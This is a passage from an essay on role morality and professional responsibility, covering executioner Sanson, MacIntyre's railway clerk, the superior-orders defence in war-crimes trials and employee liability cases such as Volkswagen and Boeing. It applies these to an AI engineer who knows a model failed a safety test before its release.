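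Wasserman thinks even the criminal lawyer fails the test. He discusses the Lake Pleasant case, in which a man charged with one murder told his lawyers about two other teenagers he had killed. The lawyers photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the families went on hoping that their children were alive. Luban defends the silence because criminal defence depends on confidentiality. Wasserman replies that it depends on the general practice, which one discreet tip to the police would hardly have damaged. Unlike the aid worker, who has to keep quiet to get the food through, the lawyers added almost nothing by their silence to the good that criminal defence does.

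The legal scholar Wendel describes one way to answer this question, drawing on John Rawls. Promising is useful because people can rely on one another's word, though breaking a particular promise may do slightly more good. Someone who broke promises whenever it did more good would not really be taking part in the practice of promising, because its rules are more than rules of thumb. Likewise, a lawyer who promised confidentiality except when disclosure seemed better would be offering clients something other than confidentiality.

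This is a good reason to give the rule a lot of weight, but not to follow it whatever happens. People break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if they have to take an injured stranger to hospital. Luban thought a decent person can't always ignore the consequences of acting in a role. Even if the families' grief did not outweigh confidentiality, saving an innocent person from being executed for the client's crime might.

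Wendel and Luban also disagreed about a prosecutor named Bibb, who believed after a two-year investigation that the defendants in a case were innocent, but whose superiors told him to present the case against them. According to Simon (2015), Wendel objected that the decision belonged to Bibb's superiors, who had presumably considered all the evidence Bibb knew about. Simon agrees that lawyers are not routinely free to act on their own views. But the strength of Wendel's objection depends largely on whether the superiors had in fact considered that evidence. The engineer in the release example can likewise only presume that the panel considered all the evidence until they find out whether it saw the failed test.

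### The executioner of Paris

A person can pass most of Luban's test and still do dreadful work. *Professional Detachment* (Applbaum, 1995) describes Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson kept the post through the Revolution and guillotined the king. He then served the National Convention, the Jacobins, Robespierre and the people who overthrew Robespierre, and often executed men who had recently been giving him orders. He asked his superiors to clarify instructions, gave expert opinions, and took pride in standards that he thought other executioners could best judge. Nobody prosecuted him for his work.

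Applbaum imagines Sanson defending himself to the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier, who was appalled by him. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”* summarises the exchange. Mercier says that Sanson kills for money. Sanson answers that soldiers and lawyers are also paid, and that the rule of law needs a division of labour between courts that decide and executioners who carry out their decisions. Mercier says that the law may require executions but doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. Sanson thinks it is incoherent to approve of capital punishment and condemn the man who inflicts it.

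Mercier's most damaging charge is that Sanson would kill for any master. Sanson replies that he serves social order, because without an official executioner there would be mob justice. He says he would resign if the state became too unstable for his work to prevent it. He accepts that he will sometimes kill innocent people, as long as a proper court has condemned them. He also claims that he can't refuse only the executions he disapproves of, because he would then be killing the rest on his own judgement, which would make him an assassin.

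This last argument fails, though it is clever. Mercier asks Sanson to refuse some of the executions that courts order, not to kill anyone a court hasn't condemned. Each execution Sanson still carried out would need a court's sentence, so his refusals would add a check and remove none. Similarly, soldiers who refuse to shoot prisoners don't become murderers when they next go into battle.

Sanson's division of labour also depended on the courts examining guilt properly. By the summer of 1794, the Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris was trying people without defence lawyers. An executioner who says that guilt is a matter for the court should at least notice when the court has stopped examining it.

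### "Not killing but executing"

Sanson could also argue that "killing" is the wrong word. He would say he executes people rather than kills them, just as a defence lawyer advocates zealously rather than deceives a jury. If this defence works, nobody has to explain how a role can permit killing.

Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), which grew out of the Sanson article, rejects this argument. A profession can add a new description of an act, but the old description stays true. A business that backs out of an agreement may call this non-performance of a contract, but it has still broken a promise. In the same way, Sanson has still killed the condemned man, whatever word he uses for the act.

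Some acts exist only because of a practice. Von Eschenbach mentions an umpire who calls a batter out on the third strike, which is possible only because of the rules of baseball. But the batter loses only something that the game gave him, whereas the lives of Sanson's victims did not depend on the practice of execution. Calling a killing an execution does add a morally relevant fact, that a court ordered it. If the court had the right to order the death, that may be part of a justification, but Sanson then has to defend the court.

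People also redescribe the person who acts, saying that the office or the profession did it and not the person who holds the post. Applbaum makes fun of this with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people cheat and poison one another for their own gain. In Roland, they do the same things, but each acts as a loyal trustee for somebody else, and they are all proud of their virtue. The victims are no better off in Roland. The trustees' promise to serve their clients does not justify what they do, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force, whether it comes from a contract killer or what Applbaum calls a contract liar.

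He concludes that institutions and their roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" to do what is otherwise prohibited. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions, and the defence lawyer may be one. Even then, the lawyer's permission comes from the good that trials do and the protection they give everyone, including the witness, so someone who holds the additive view could accept it.

### J and his trains

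Sanson knew what he was doing, but MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, describes an imaginary man, J, whose role kept him from knowing. J grew up in a society that taught him to do his assigned duties and not to meddle in other people's. He worked for the railways, scheduling trains, monitoring drivers and dealing with breakdowns. Early on he was mildly curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors told him firmly to take no interest, and he got into the habit of not noticing. Later the trains carried munitions, and Jews on their way to extermination camps. When people questioned him afterwards, he said sincerely that he had not known, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty.

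A role can sometimes require a person to ignore facts. In MacIntyre's example, an examiner is right to give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even though the candidate is arrogant and will become worse. But a lost property clerk who returns a handgun to an owner he knows is dangerously paranoid is responsible for what he knew, even though returning property is his job. If he didn't know, he may be responsible for not finding out. MacIntyre gives no formula for telling such cases apart, but he says a moral agent must be able to do it and give reasons.

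J's reason for his ignorance was that he followed his society's standards about what to attend to. MacIntyre answers that people are responsible for those standards too, in that they must sometimes question them. J assumed his assigned responsibilities were the only ones he had, and never asked why. So he was responsible for his ignorance and, indirectly, for his part in the murders.

This may seem harsh, because MacIntyre also thinks that people can't question their roles by themselves. They need an identity apart from their jobs, other people who will criticise their judgements, and a sense of being accountable as human beings and not just as role-holders. A society can make these hard to find. MacIntyre took part in a study of American power companies in the 1970s and noticed that executives answered much the same question differently when they spoke as executives, as parents or as citizens,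 and seemed unaware of it. As executives, they could not consider a policy of using less electricity overall.

MacIntyre calls this compartmentalisation and denies that it makes people passive victims. Stopping every thought that leads outside the job takes a peculiar self-discipline, which nobody can impose without the person's cooperation. J cooperated by giving up his curiosity when his superiors told him to, and he later defended his way of life with pride. The argument is less convincing for someone who never felt any curiosity to suppress and knew nobody who might have prompted it. That person seems less responsible than J, though it is hard to say by how much.

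MacIntyre suggests that people should always ask about their own society "what it needs you and others not to know". An employee can ask the same about their company.

### Two claims from AI companies

People in AI companies sometimes say that safety is another team's job, and Luban's test gives this claim limited support. A company needs some people to build models and others to review them, because builders are poor judges of their own work and nobody can check everything. If the company does enough good to justify its existence, the engineer's role then includes a duty to leave release decisions to a review panel. The role also permits an engineer who has heard of no fault to deploy an approved model without repeating the panel's tests.

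A duty to leave decisions to a panel doesn't cover an engineer who knows about a failed test and keeps quiet. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality requires silence, but the engineer's duty doesn't require anyone to hide results from the panel, which can't do its work without them. The link between the duty and the act is therefore missing, and the engineer is in much the same position as the clerk with the handgun.

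A role can also rely on safeguards that the institution doesn't provide. If the safety team gets two days to examine a model, or can advise but not delay a release, engineers who leave safety to that team may be relying on a check that doesn't work. Employees who rely on another team's work should have some idea of whether that team can do it.

Some evidence suggests that developers define their responsibility narrowly. In interviews for *This is Just a Prototype* (2020), developers felt most responsible for finding bugs and meeting project goals. They had wider ethical worries, but these did not affect how they worked.

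A company might also say that its job is to compete and that regulators set the limits. This is closer to the defence lawyer's argument, because it relies on a system of opposed parties to turn one-sided effort into a good result. Applbaum says anyone who argues this way has to show how the system produces that result, and that the conditions it needs are met.

A criminal trial has several such conditions. The prosecutor has at least as many resources as the defence, and is there to expose the weak points in its case. The prosecutor can also question the passer-by again to repair her reputation. A judge controls what both sides may do, and the jury hears both sides before anyone acts on the verdict.

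Competition between AI companies provides much less of this. Rivals may advertise each other's faults, but they usually can't see each other's internal tests, and a race to release first puts the same pressure on all of them. Customers can leave, but only once they notice a problem, and the person a model harms may not be a customer. In the release example, nobody outside the company knows that the model failed a test, so no outsider can argue the user's side.

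A regulator is the closest equivalent to a judge. If it could see the failed test, hear from independent experts and stop the release, it would do much of what a court does, and engineers could reasonably leave more to it. But a regulator that learns only what the company chooses to report can't set limits on dangers it doesn't know about. The argument for deferring to the regulator is weaker still if the company lobbies for looser rules and then treats those rules as the full extent of its duties.

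Wasserstrom was willing to let a lawyer be one-sided for a criminal defendant, who faces the power of the state. The same reasoning counts against letting a developer be one-sided for a large AI company, which is usually much stronger than a user with a medical question.

Professional rules might make up for some of this, as they do for lawyers, but they are weaker in AI. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* reports that developers often do not follow the existing codes for engineering and computing, and mentions lack of education and competitive pressure as possible reasons.

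Companies often add that if they don't release a model, somebody else will. Applbaum separates this from a stronger claim that is easily confused with it, that somebody else will do something worse. He thinks the weaker claim may be true but justifies little. The stronger claim would justify a lot, but he denies that it holds for the adversary practices he discusses. It could hold for a particular AI release if a rival were about to launch a more dangerous model and this release would prevent that. The company would need evidence of both, and the existence of competitors isn't enough.

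### AI developers as moral agents

In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) draw on Applbaum and MacIntyre to ask what makes a good AI developer. Applbaum sees nothing incoherent in a role that someone can perform well only by being bad, so meeting an employer's standards isn't enough to make someone a good developer. Griffin, Green and Welie argue that the industry unjustifiably treats developers as central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents. They also examine excuses based on shared work, using studies in which researchers asked developers about their moral agency.

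The same studies suggest that developers are less like J than one might fear. Griffin, Green and Welie find that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role. In MacIntyre's terms, they have an identity apart from the job but lack critics, because they have no strong community to which they can submit their choices for ethical scrutiny. They often also lack a workplace that lets them act on their judgement.

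Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctoral research. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she describes one who had to balance fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding the trade-off. She says developers at conferences scrutinize the technical side of each other's models, but ethical scrutiny carries no prestige. She thinks companies have an interest in treating developers as "code monkeys" who don't ask about the bigger picture. J's superiors treated him similarly when they told him to ignore the freight.

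She would leave legal responsibility with the companies that deploy systems or with their chief executives, but she thinks developers have a duty to account for their own choices. Her example is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. She points out that somebody set those parameters, yet the public discussion never included the developers.

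A developer who sees an ethical problem and has nobody to discuss it with deserves more sympathy than J, who did not look, but can't claim J's ignorance. MacIntyre's account also implies that where critics are missing, developers can supply the scrutiny he thinks moral agents need by questioning one another's work. The engineer in the release example could start by showing the failed test to someone on another team and asking whether they would deploy the model.

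## Why do courts reject the defence of superior orders, and what remains of it?

Since 1945, international courts have consistently refused to accept superior orders, the claim that the accused acted because a superior commanded it, as a complete defence. They have done so even though soldiers have a better case for obedience than lawyers or engineers do. The law punishes soldiers for refusing an order, and in wartime they often can't leave. If any position could remove its holder's responsibility, one would expect a soldier's to do so.

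### Two hospital ships

After the First World War, the Allies let Germany try its own suspects. *When Justice Is Left to the Losers* (Neuner, 2014) counts 12 trials of 17 men before the German Supreme Court in Leipzig between January 1921 and July 1922. The French prime minister called them a parody of justice. Two of the trials concerned attacks on hospital ships by submarine officers who pleaded superior orders. One ended in acquittal and the other in conviction.

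Karl Neumann admitted torpedoing the *Dover Castle*, a British hospital ship. His superiors had told him that the enemy was misusing hospital ships, and had ordered attacks on them as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to the other side's breach of the rules. According to the UN War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1947), the judges acquitted him because this information entitled him to believe that the reprisal was legitimate. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, the president of the court said that all civilised nations accept that a superior's orders cover a subordinate.

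The other ship was the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship that a submarine sank in the summer of 1918. Its commander, Helmut Patzig, tried to hide the crime by having his men fire on the lifeboats. Two of his officers, Dithmar and Boldt, stood trial in Leipzig without him. The court convicted them of manslaughter and sentenced each to four years, The New York Times reported in *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921).

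In both trials, the same German statute made the superior alone responsible for a crime committed under orders, unless the subordinate knew that the order had a criminal purpose. Neumann could say that he had believed his superiors about the reprisal, but Dithmar and Boldt could not claim a similar belief about attacking people in lifeboats. The judges accepted that subordinates may normally assume an order is lawful, but not in the rare cases where its illegality is "universally known to everybody, including also the accused". A later Nuernberg Military Tribunal quoted this passage.

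This is the origin of manifest illegality, the test under which the plea fails if any reasonable person would have seen that the order was unlawful. The Leipzig judges seem to have used obviousness mainly as proof of what the two officers knew. Later rules made obviousness a separate standard, so a court can convict someone who sincerely failed to notice that the order was unlawful. Under those rules, sincerity would not excuse a man like Kretschmer, the pharmacist in a killing unit who took his qualms for weakness.

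### How the rule hardened

Britain's position between the wars was confused. In June 1921 the Attorney General told Parliament that English law did not recognise the German rule (Hansard, 1921). But until April 1944 the British army's manual was more lenient than the German statute. Under the manual, soldiers who broke the laws of war on orders were not war criminals, and the enemy could punish only their commanders. The War Office then reversed this passage, and the US Army changed a similar one later that year.

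On 13 March 1944, a few weeks before the British change, the German submarine commander Heinz Eck sank a Greek steamship, the *Peleus*, in the Atlantic. For about five hours his men fired a machine gun and threw grenades at the rafts and wreckage where the survivors had taken refuge. Three of the ship's crew lived. At the trial in Hamburg in 1945, defence lawyers objected that the new text of the manual was not valid. The UN War Crimes Commission replied that a manual only describes the law, and that the old text had described it wrongly. That answer would be hard on a British soldier who had relied on the manual, but the Germans had less reason to complain, because their own Supreme Court had condemned nearly identical conduct in 1921.

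The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, admitted that no sailor can carry a library of international law. He said that if judging the order's legality had required careful study, the court might well think it unfair to hold the subordinates responsible. But he thought it must have been obvious "to the most rudimentary intelligence" that they could not lawfully kill helpless survivors. The court convicted all five men and sentenced three to death, including the submarine's doctor.

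One of the other two was the submarine's chief engineer, Hans Lenz. He had told Eck that he disagreed with the order and had gone below. Later he came back on deck and saw a rating named Schwender about to fire the machine gun. Lenz took the gun and fired it himself because, he explained, he thought Schwender too poor a sailor to be trusted with such an order. Nobody had ordered Lenz to shoot. He was sentenced to life imprisonment. The Commission supposed that his earlier objection had probably counted for something, but an objection evidently does little for a person who then joins in.

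The modern rule appears in Article 8 of the Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which the Allies signed in August 1945. Superior orders do not free a defendant from responsibility but may reduce the punishment. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission restated the rule as Nuremberg Principle IV, under which orders do not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

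The third is Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It brings the plea back, but only for an accused who meets all of these conditions:

1. they were under a legal obligation to obey the government or superior concerned;
2. they did not know that the order was unlawful;
3. the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the plea is available only for war crimes.

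### Should orders ever excuse?

Article 8 sets an absolute rule that orders never excuse a crime, while Article 33 uses a version of the manifest illegality rule, under which they sometimes do.

The main argument for the absolute rule is that nobody has a duty to obey an unlawful order, so such an order cannot justify a crime. A second, practical argument is that if each subordinate could point to a superior, responsibility for a state's crimes would pass up the chain of command to one or two people. In 1945 the most important of them, Hitler, was dead. Defenders of the rule can add that it is less harsh than it looks, because a subordinate who was deceived or threatened can still plead that.

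Supporters of the manifest illegality rule argue that soldiers have to act quickly, on little information, and that most orders they receive are lawful. If soldiers had to judge every order at their own risk, they would hesitate over the lawful ones too. It also seems unfair to threaten them with a court martial if they disobey and a war crimes trial if they obey, unless the right answer was plain. Even the stricter British text of 1944 conceded that soldiers under war discipline cannot scrupulously weigh the legal merits of an order.

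In many cases the two rules lead to the same result. In a judgment included in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook, an American tribunal at Nuremberg held that an order cannot justify murder. It added that a subordinate who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the order was illegal lacks the intent that a crime requires. A judge can therefore reject the defence of superior orders and still acquit somebody like Neumann.

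The rules differ on a soldier who doubts an order but obeys it without asking questions. Article 33 seems to allow him the defence if the order is not manifestly unlawful, since he does not know that it is unlawful. The American tribunal's test would probably be less favourable to him, because he might have found out by asking a question or two.

Honest ignorance also becomes harder to plead as the law becomes more specific. In March 1944 a German general, Anton Dostler, had 15 captured American soldiers shot without trial. He relied on an order from Hitler that presented such killings as reprisals, much as Neumann's superiors had presented the attacks on hospital ships. An American military commission convicted him. The UN War Crimes Commission commented that the 1929 Geneva Convention expressly forbade reprisals against prisoners, so no soldier, and certainly no general, could claim to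 have thought them legitimate.

### Kill or be killed

Courts often give a lighter sentence to someone who acted under orders, which amounts to a partial excuse. Schwender, the only enlisted sailor on trial in the *Peleus* case, got 15 years, and the Commission thought the court had probably taken Eck's order into account. But two officers who pleaded the same order were shot.

Duress is a separate plea, in which the accused relies on a threat that accompanies the order, usually of death or serious injury, rather than on the order itself. Its hardest test came before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court. The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997) recounts that a squad of soldiers shot about 1,200 Muslim men at Branjevo farm in July 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica. Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the squad, killed about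 100 of them. He said that he had objected, and that he would have been killed if he had refused.

The ICTY judges who first sentenced Erdemovic, to ten years, considered the order and the threat separately. They explained that under the tribunal's statute, the order could at most reduce his sentence. His best hope of acquittal was therefore a defence of duress, based on the threat. On appeal, five judges split three to two over whether duress can be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. The ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997) summarises both sides.

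Judges McDonald and Vohrah, with whom Judge Li agreed on this point, held that duress cannot excuse killing. They found no settled international rule, because civil law countries generally allow duress as a defence even to murder and most common law countries do not. So they decided largely on policy. If threats could excuse killing, criminals could give their agents immunity by threatening them. Judges can also take duress into account when sentencing, and in some cases might impose no punishment.

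They also argued that because a soldier's job carries the risk of dying, the law may expect a soldier like Erdemović to resist threats that would overcome a civilian. On this reasoning, the role that made him subject to orders also weakened his excuse.

President Cassese thought that if no special rule excluded murder from the defence of duress, the ordinary rule had to apply. He set strict conditions: the threat must be immediate and grave, the accused must have no other way to avert it, the crime must not be out of proportion to the harm threatened, and the accused must not have brought the situation on himself. Judge Stephen examined why the common law refuses the defence for murder. Its reason, that a person should die rather than kill an innocent, assumes that dying would save somebody. On Erdemović's account, the men at the farm would have died whatever he did.

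Stephen's argument seems right about blame. The majority's argument concerns the incentives that acquittals would create, so it would apply equally to someone who deserved no blame. It is also doubtful that the prospect of prison years later deters a man who expects to be shot within the minute. But courts have reasons to convict that people making ordinary moral judgments do not, such as the need to tell armed men clearly that they may not kill civilians.

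Erdemović pleaded guilty again and got five years. The ICTY's *Drazen Erdemovic sentenced to 5 Years of imprisonment* (1998) quotes the finding that he ran a real risk of death and "had to kill or be killed". The judges also wrote that he had no choice. This is hard to reconcile with Principle IV, which makes responsibility depend on a moral choice having been possible. Perhaps he did have one, because he could have chosen to die, but then almost everyone who acts under a threat has a moral choice, and the condition would excuse almost none of them.

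The Rome Statute, which states adopted four months later, came closer to the dissenters' view. Article 31 allows duress as a defence to any crime in the court's jurisdiction if the accused faced imminent death or serious injury, acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, and did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they were avoiding. Judges could still disagree about whether a man who kills a hundred people to save himself meets the last condition if all of them were about to die anyway.

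### The firm that supplied Zyklon B

These rules apply to civilians as well as soldiers. *The Hadamar Trial* describes the case against the staff of a German sanatorium who had poisoned patients from Allied countries. The staff claimed that German law required the killing of incurable people, but *The Hadamar Trial* notes that they proved at most an administrative order from Hitler's office. An American commission convicted them.

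The closest precedent for employees of a private company came in March 1946, when a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow. The firm distributed Zyklon B, a prussic acid gas for killing lice and other vermin, and its customers included the SS. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy, and Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was its senior gassing technician. The prosecution charged them with supplying gas to kill Allied nationals in concentration camps, knowing what it was for. The UN War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) sets out the evidence and the legal advice.

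The verdict depended on whether Tesch knew that his firm's gas was being used to kill people. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders. According to the report, they told Tesch that burying Jews after shooting them was becoming unhygienic, and he proposed gassing people in enclosed spaces, as his firm did with vermin. Sehm said he copied this down but burnt the note the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that the gas was killing people and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied everything. His lawyer added that supplying a product with legitimate uses was no war crime, but the court evidently disagreed.

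There was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew the gas was being used to kill people. He ran the firm while Tesch travelled, for up to 200 days a year, with access to all the books and the power to do anything Tesch could do. The judge advocate told the court that the case against him rested on the "general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". The prosecution pointed to the size of the deliveries, nearly two tons a month to Auschwitz by early 1944. Weinbacher's lawyer answered that killing people took so much less gas than killing insects that the extra amount would not have been noticeable. This was a serious reply, and inferring knowledge from a man's position in a firm is a weak basis for hanging him.

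Weinbacher's lawyer also argued that his client was only an employee, like Sehm and the stenographer who had filed Tesch's reports, and that nobody was prosecuting them despite what they said they had known. The comparison hurt his defence because Weinbacher, unlike a bookkeeper, could cancel a delivery.

Drosihn's case showed why this power mattered. He travelled for about half the year and had checked delousing chambers in several camps. He claimed he had once told Tesch that he had seen things there that were contrary to human dignity. But he took no part in sales. The judge advocate asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, knowing how the SS used the gas could not make him guilty.

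The court acquitted Drosihn and sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death. Both were executed despite their lawyers' pleas in mitigation. Tesch's lawyer said that any cooperation had come under enormous pressure from the SS, which would have achieved its aims by other means. Weinbacher's lawyer said that his client might have thought the gas's final use was Tesch's responsibility, and that the Gestapo would have come for Weinbacher if he had refused to supply it.

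Military courts of this kind gave no reasoned judgments, as the chairman of the UN War Crimes Commission complained in his foreword to the reports. So nobody can be sure whether Drosihn was acquitted because he lacked power or because the prosecution had not proved that he knew. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow Case* (2017), an account from a German educational project, attributes the acquittal to his lack of provable influence over sales. It also reports that he had taught courses for the SS, which he had denied on oath, and that he returned to the firm as a partner after the trial.

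The direction about power sensibly limits criminal guilt for supplying something, but it does not settle whether Drosihn acted well. He had seen enough in the camps to complain to his employer, so it is fair to ask why he kept working for the firm, whether or not he could have affected its sales.

### What this means for an AI company

The crimes in these trials have no counterpart in an ordinary dispute about releasing a model, but we can still compare the reasoning about orders and power. An executive who knows of a danger and can stop a release is in a position like Weinbacher's, and being an employee too doesn't excuse them. A researcher in another department who hears a rumour about the model is closer to Drosihn's position. The engineer in the release example falls between them. They can't overrule the panel, but they can decline to do their own part and send the panel the failed test.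 The judge advocate asked about the power to influence as well as to prevent, and by that wording the engineer has some power.

On most points an engineer's plea of orders is weaker than a soldier's. An employment contract usually requires people to follow reasonable instructions, but not to break the law, so it probably would not create the legal obligation that Article 33 requires. An engineer who refuses an order risks dismissal, while a soldier risks prison. An engineer can also resign, which a witness at Dostler's trial said German officers could not do during the war. Losing a salary or a work visa can cause serious hardship and may be a reason to blame someone less, but it falls far short of the threat of death or serious injury that the law of duress requires.

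The defence of superior orders arises only when somebody has committed a crime, and most disputed releases are probably lawful. In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, a brief on military systems that use AI, Walker-Munro distinguishes unlawful orders from orders that are merely negligent because they carry a high risk, and describes a right to disobey only the unlawful ones. An instruction to deploy a model that failed one test looks more like a negligent order. An engineer therefore can't use the test of manifest illegality to decide whether to carry it out, but since the engineer is not a soldier, it doesn't follow that they should.

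Engineers would be mistaken to use that legal test as a moral standard. Courts use it to decide whom to punish, and they require obvious illegality because soldiers lack time, information and legal training. The engineer in the example has the test result and is not under fire. An engineer who treated everything short of obvious illegality as permitted would have qualms about very few releases.

Walker-Munro's account of soldiers' duties is more useful here than the legal test. Soldiers may presume that an order is lawful if nothing about it is clearly illegal and the superior is acting within their professional competence. They must also be willing to enquire, and to seek clarification when an order is ambiguous. He thinks there may be more time to question an order, and to check what an automated system has reported, when the order does not involve force. He warns that a system's past reliability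 does not guarantee its future performance. For the engineer, a failed test is a reason to enquire, and an earlier model's good record would not remove that reason.

The legal test can still help when an instruction is plainly wrong. If the engineer is ordered to announce that the model passed every safety test, the deception is obvious without a lawyer, and in some circumstances it could be fraud. An order to release the model with a warning about the failed test is less clear. The engineer might reasonably ask the company's lawyers about it, but their answer would settle only whether the release was legal.

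## When are engineers legally liable for work their employer told them to do?

Even if no law forbids a release, someone it injures can sue for damages. In the release example, the user who followed the model's medical advice would most likely sue the company, but they could usually sue the engineer as well, and having followed a manager's instructions is not a defence.

### Two defendants for one wrong

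The American rule, set out in section 7.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, is that a person who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) remains liable for it even if they acted as an employee and with the employer's authority. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), written for law students, calls this rule easy: "An agent is always liable for the agent's own torts." The Restatement summarizes the law on people who act for others, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls it the most authoritative text on that law. It isn't a statute, but judges often follow it.

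A separate rule, which Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces, makes employers liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver, the delivery company or both, though she can't collect the same damages twice. The company's liability is added to the driver's, so tort law doesn't excuse employees just because their employer is also responsible.

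An employer's order affects who ultimately pays the damages. According to Lumen Learning's *Agent’s Personal Liability for Torts and Contracts; Termination of Agency*, an employee who commits a tort at the employer's direction is still liable to the victim but owes the employer nothing. If the employer never authorised the wrongful act, the employee must repay any damages the employer had to pay.

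### Why injured people rarely sue engineers

Victims tend to sue the company rather than the engineer, mainly because the company usually has far more money and has insurance. Since the company is liable anyway, adding the engineer to the suit rarely gets the victim more money.

The employer often has to pay even when somebody sues the employee. In California, where many AI companies are based, section 2802 of the Labor Code requires employers to cover employees' losses from obeying directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the directions were unlawful. This would probably protect an engineer who had misgivings about deploying a model but thought the release was lawful, though probably not one who announced that the model had passed every safety test, knowing this was fraud.

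English law once looked harsher on employees. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The employer's insurers paid the father and then sued the son in the employer's name, and the House of Lords let them recover the money. The ruling was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims again, except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

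The victim may also find it hard to show that the engineer owed them a duty. Under section 7.02 of the Restatement, an employee who breaks a duty to their employer is liable to an outsider only if they also broke a duty to that outsider. According to an article in Business Law Today on limited liability companies, it matters whether the victim was physically harmed or only lost money. People generally owe everyone reasonable care not to injure them physically, but courts are much less willing to find a duty to protect a stranger's finances.

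The user in the release example has a stronger case against the engineer who deployed the model because the injury was physical and the failed test made it foreseeable. But the engineer could argue that relying on an expert panel was reasonable care, and a jury might agree if the panel had seen the result. A claim against an evaluator who merely left the result out of a report might be weaker, even though the evaluator's conduct looks morally worse. The evaluator's duty to report may be owed only to the company, and courts are reluctant to hold people liable for failing to protect strangers.

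### Volkswagen, Madoff and Boeing

An employer can pay damages on an employee's behalf, but the employee has to serve any prison sentence personally. Courts hearing criminal cases against employees also tend to examine closely what each person knew.

In 2006 James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, was working with colleagues on a diesel engine for the American market when they realised that it could not meet the new US emissions limits and still appeal to customers. They designed software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. Liang later moved to the United States to help launch the cars, and he knew that the company was hiding the software from regulators. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His lawyer told the court that he was no mastermind and had acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer. Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months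 in prison, four more than prosecutors had asked for, and fined him $200,000.

Oliver Schmidt ran Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan and had not designed anything. By his own account, he learned of the emissions cheating only in the summer of 2015. That August, he met with a senior California regulator and concealed the software from him. He wrote to Judge Cox that he had followed a script approved by managers and a company lawyer, and that he felt the company had misused him. Cox sentenced him to seven years in prison, the maximum under his plea agreement, and described him as a key conspirator who had seen a chance to advance his career.

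Schmidt's sentence was about twice as long as Liang's, although Schmidt had known for months and Liang for years. Liang had cooperated with investigators early on, which explains some of the difference. Schmidt was also more senior, and he lied in person to an official who was trying to find out the truth. A company lawyer's approval of the script did little to help him. It may show that the company shared the blame, but Schmidt knew the facts the script hid.

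More senior people faced trial in Germany. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel development got four and a half years in prison, and the former head of drive electronics got two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, denies wrongdoing. His trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks because of his health.

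The programmers Jerome O'Hara and George Perez worked for Bernard Madoff, whose investment business made no real trades and paid old clients with new clients' money. They wrote programs that produced false trading records to show auditors and regulators. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2009 civil complaint, the two men closed their own accounts with Madoff in 2006 and told him they would produce no more false records. O'Hara's notes from the time read, "I won't lie any longer. Next time, I say 'ask Frank'". Frank DiPascali, Madoff's deputy, then offered them more money. Each man accepted a bonus and a pay rise of about 25%, and they built tools that let other people produce the records.

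At trial the programmers said they had only programmed what they were told to and had not understood the fraud. A jury convicted them in 2014, and each got two and a half years. Like Lenz, the submarine engineer who objected to an order and then fired the gun himself, they gained little from having objected. Their refusal was evidence that they knew what the programs were for. They would have been in a much better position if they had kept refusing, at least for what happened after that point.

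Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with the officials who decided how much training the plane's pilots would need. In November 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS, a system that could push the plane's nose down automatically, worked at much lower speeds than he had told them. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that he then kept this from the officials, who therefore left MCAS out of the training requirements. The system later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

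Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS, that he had thought the simulator was faulty, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him in less than two hours. In an agreement with prosecutors a year earlier, Boeing had accepted responsibility for fraud by its employees and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator. Forkner was the only employee to stand trial. His acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not establish what he knew.

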